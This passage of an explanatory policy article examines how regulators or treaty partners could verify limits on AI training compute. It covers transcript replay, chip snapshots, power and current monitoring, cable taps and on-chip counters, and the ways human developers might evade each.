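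Snapshots make the deception harder because a chip used for the secret run would log shards of the secret model, which wouldn't match the invented permitted run. The developer would need a false transcript that ends at the secret model's real weights, which is the data-forging problem. Shavit's scheme therefore depends less on how hard forgery is than a plain tally of chip time does, but it needs trustworthy software on every chip.

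A developer can also exaggerate its work without inventing any weights. It could report one job several times, or submit code full of calculations whose results are never used, then skip those calculations in the real run. It could also claim to have run a large model when it had predicted the model's answers using less compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for duplicate jobs, checking the code for unused calculations, and requiring intermediate results to match as well as final ones. The RAND researchers consider the unused calculations the hardest of the three to detect.

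A developer could also defeat the replay with malicious code, by hiding finished weights in the training data and submitting "training" code that copies them into the model at the right moment. The replay would then match the record. To prevent this, the verifier could require the code to compute the loss, the gradient and the update in separate functions, and replace the developer's gradient function with its own.

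### The slack in chip efficiency

Even with an honest transcript, the verifier has to convert operations into chip time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the conversion as

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software.

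If a developer reports 35% utilisation but achieves 45%, the declared work takes only 35/45 of the reported time, leaving 22% of it for other computation. Meta's published figures of 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 30.84 million GPU-hours work out to about 35% of the H100's peak. At 45%, the same hours would have yielded 4.9 × 10^25 operations, enough for the declared model and another 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold. A low figure can have innocent explanations, such as interruptions and restarts, and a verifier would have to allow for them.

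The verifier could protect itself by assuming that everyone achieves 45% utilisation, but an honest developer at 35% utilisation could then account for only 78% of its chip-hours and would look guilty. Dishonest developers can exploit any margin wide enough for honest ones, as they can with the tolerance in a replay. The RAND researchers suggest modelling the best utilisation a given workload can reach, and perhaps helping less efficient developers to reach it. Rival states may not want to give that help, because it would transfer technology.

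The compute total also depends on which operations the verifier counts. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them when needed. The chip then performs more operations than the model requires, so a hardware counter and the six-operations rule can give different totals for the same honest run.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, which a meter outside the chip can measure without relying on the developer's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much hidden computing such a meter could rule out. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. A meter can't confirm that the declared work ran, and they leave that check to methods such as replay.

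The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the voltage and where the data is stored, all of which the developer controls. Suppose the developer declares 100 operations, each of which could legitimately take between 0.8 and 1.2 joules. The verifier then has to accept a total as high as 120 joules. If the developer runs the declared work at 0.8 joules per operation, it has 40 joules left, enough for 80 unnoticed hidden operations if each takes only 0.5 joules.

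With D declared operations, the energy limit on hidden operations is

[(r_high − r_low) · D + ΔE₀] / r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about everything else, such as idle power and cooling. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The final bound is the smaller of the two limits.

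Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's peak capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the A100 runs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as the 16-bit ones a developer might declare. The worst case combines the most favourable value of each quantity, and a real developer may not be able to achieve them all at once. But a schedule built to match the expected energy still hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity.

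If the verifier can rerun the declared work under the observed conditions and impose other restrictions, the bound falls to 0.059. This result is the strongest quantitative case for combining transcripts with physical measurements, but the bound still isn't negligible. Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours had a peak capacity of about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and 5.9% of that is 6.5 × 10^24, or about two-thirds of the EU threshold. The percentage might be different for the H100.

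### Chips missing from the list

This accounting covers only chips the verifier knows about. At 50% utilisation, about 640 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in a year. A hidden group of that size would be small compared with the clusters developers now use for their largest models.

Chip production is concentrated enough to make a directory plausible. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range suitable for efficient training. Inspectors could monitor their production lines and track the chips through packaging and resale, and the last recorded holder would be accountable for any missing batch. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. Shavit accepts that these chips set a minimum size for the training runs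 the scheme can reliably detect.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds inspections, cameras, satellite images, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. Building and running a hidden data centre takes construction workers, suppliers and maintenance staff, any of whom might talk. The paper aims only to detect uses of thousands of chips over several months. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days at 50% utilisation would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, so a system could meet this aim and still miss a run above the EU threshold.

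### Training labelled as inference

A developer with enough declared chips can hide a training run without using undeclared ones, by claiming that the declared chips were being used to answer customers' questions at the time.

The verifier can check inference much as it replays training, by rerunning a random sample of the declared prompts and checking the outputs, for example with the fingerprints that Prime Intellect used for generated text. Shavit's snapshots would help too, because a chip that is only serving a model should hold the weights of a declared model. Shavit saw no reliable way to tell other work, such as climate simulations, from training, and would exempt some chips for now. With those exemptions, the scheme shows only that no forbidden training ran on the chips the owner allowed the verifier to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests moving work like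 climate simulations to ordinary processors or designing a replay test for it.

Two recent studies tested whether hidden training can be recognised from electrical signals alone. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current drawn while the GPU was idling, reading prompts and generating text, and used it to flag anything else. Although the model was fitted without any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When short bursts of training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

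These are strong results for a cheap sensor, but the test covered only one chip and a model with 168 million weights. If the false-alarm rate held for each of 16,384 chips, inspectors would get about 1,900 false alarms an hour. They could presumably ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, since large training runs synchronize many chips.

The recording of honest work is the weak point, because the developer controls the chips while the verifier makes the recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the recorded windows would exceed it. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold raised it so much that, in one run where training shared the chip with inference, the monitor missed all of the training. The monitor also raised fewer alarms on honest work, so false alarms didn't reveal the problem. Running some known training as a test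 wouldn't have revealed it either, because the monitor still recognised training that had the chip to itself. Kimpson also didn't test the monitor against a developer who adapts the disguise to it.

The other study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), looked for training in the power use of a whole data centre. A large run produces a regular rhythm in power use because the chips finish each step together. In simulated power data, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. At that rate, a run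 that would normally take 10^25 operations would take 1.9 to 3.7 × 10^25. The extra compute makes a cap on chips more effective even when the monitor fails.

A different approach is to keep the results of a secret training run inside the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every data cable that enters or leaves the building. The taps would hash all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and check it in a secure facility. A gateway device would remove signals hidden in message timing or headers. This wouldn't measure compute, but a secretly trained model is worth much less if neither its weights nor its answers can leave the building. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, so this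 part could be tested fairly soon.

### Split runs and inherited compute

A developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one stopped. This wouldn't reduce its total compute for the year, but it could keep every reported run below a threshold that applies to single models. Shavit proposes requiring starting weights generated from a known seed, an idea that Choi and colleagues later developed. If a developer openly continues from an existing model, the verifier has to add up the compute across the whole chain of transcripts.

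Splitting a run between companies or cloud providers is harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an analysis showing that a developer could present the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. No single provider would see anything unusual. Providers could share their records, or inspectors could follow Shavit's suggestion and treat all chip owners as one prover with all the world's chips, though this would require many more inspections.

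New training methods make it more practical to split a training run across sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. It's unclear whether this can work for the largest models, but it weakens the assumption that a big run must happen in one easily visible building.

A model can also benefit from compute used to train an earlier one. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so a developer can improve a large model considerably while reporting very little compute. It might also train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one below the threshold. A verifier with transcripts for both could add the two figures together, and a full account of the developer's chips should reveal the larger model's training. But the EU's guidelines don't count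 the larger model's compute towards the smaller model's total, so the rule would have to change as well as the verification. If the earlier model came from another company that published its weights, the developer used little compute itself, and a limit on its own chips won't cover the compute used to train that earlier model.

### Counting operations inside the chip

The most direct remedy would be a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts every operation the chip performs. The verifier could then add up the readings instead of inferring the total from transcripts and power use. The verifier would still need transcripts to find out what the operations were for.

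Ansari describes three designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the AI chip, each allowing a fixed amount of work before it needs a new authorisation. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari doubts that circuits this small could resist attacks that measure their power use. Another design seals the chip in a case with a separate guard processor, which checks everything going in or out. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to use the performance counters that H100s already have for debugging. Anyone who controls the chip's firmware can reach these counters, so they suit a cooperative company better than a hostile state.

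None of these designs has a working prototype meant for governance. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had one. Even on that schedule, a widely deployed meter is five and a half to eight years away.

### How ready are these methods?

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms by technical readiness, based on published descriptions, and uses the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The table shows the mechanisms most relevant to a compute limit.

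| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI training |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training | Requires research and development |
| Operation counter on the chip | Requires research and development |

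The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are thus among the least mature. Ansari adds that time may be short, since chip registries and mandatory meters depend on a few manufacturers dominating production, which may not last. According to Ansari, Mueller is more sceptical and holds that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

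Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more optimistic. They present compute limits as the first use for their cryptographic design, in which a developer would repeatedly prove during training that the run was still below an agreed total. Even if they meet their 36-month forecast, the verifier would have to account for the developer's other chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* falls between these positions. It describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, based on chip features, network taps, physical sensors combined with replay, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The researchers found a plausible response to every method of evasion they identified. But they expect that states could circumvent the technical methods until these are developed and tested much further, and they consider physical sensors suitable only where a fairly small amount of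 undeclared compute is tolerable.

Estimates of utilisation, power use and the number of chips are each uncertain enough to hide close to 10^25 operations at a big developer. A treaty meant to prevent a secret run of 10^27 operations could tolerate that uncertainty much more easily than a regulator trying to tell 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25.

No published trial appears to have combined snapshots, transcripts, chip inspections and a full count of compute at a working data centre. Kimpson's experiment tested one sensor on one chip. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, but the pilot used secure hardware to keep safety evaluations confidential, not to measure training. The RAND researchers recommend voluntary pilots at companies first, then tests in which expert teams try to defeat the methods, and only then mass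 production of the equipment.
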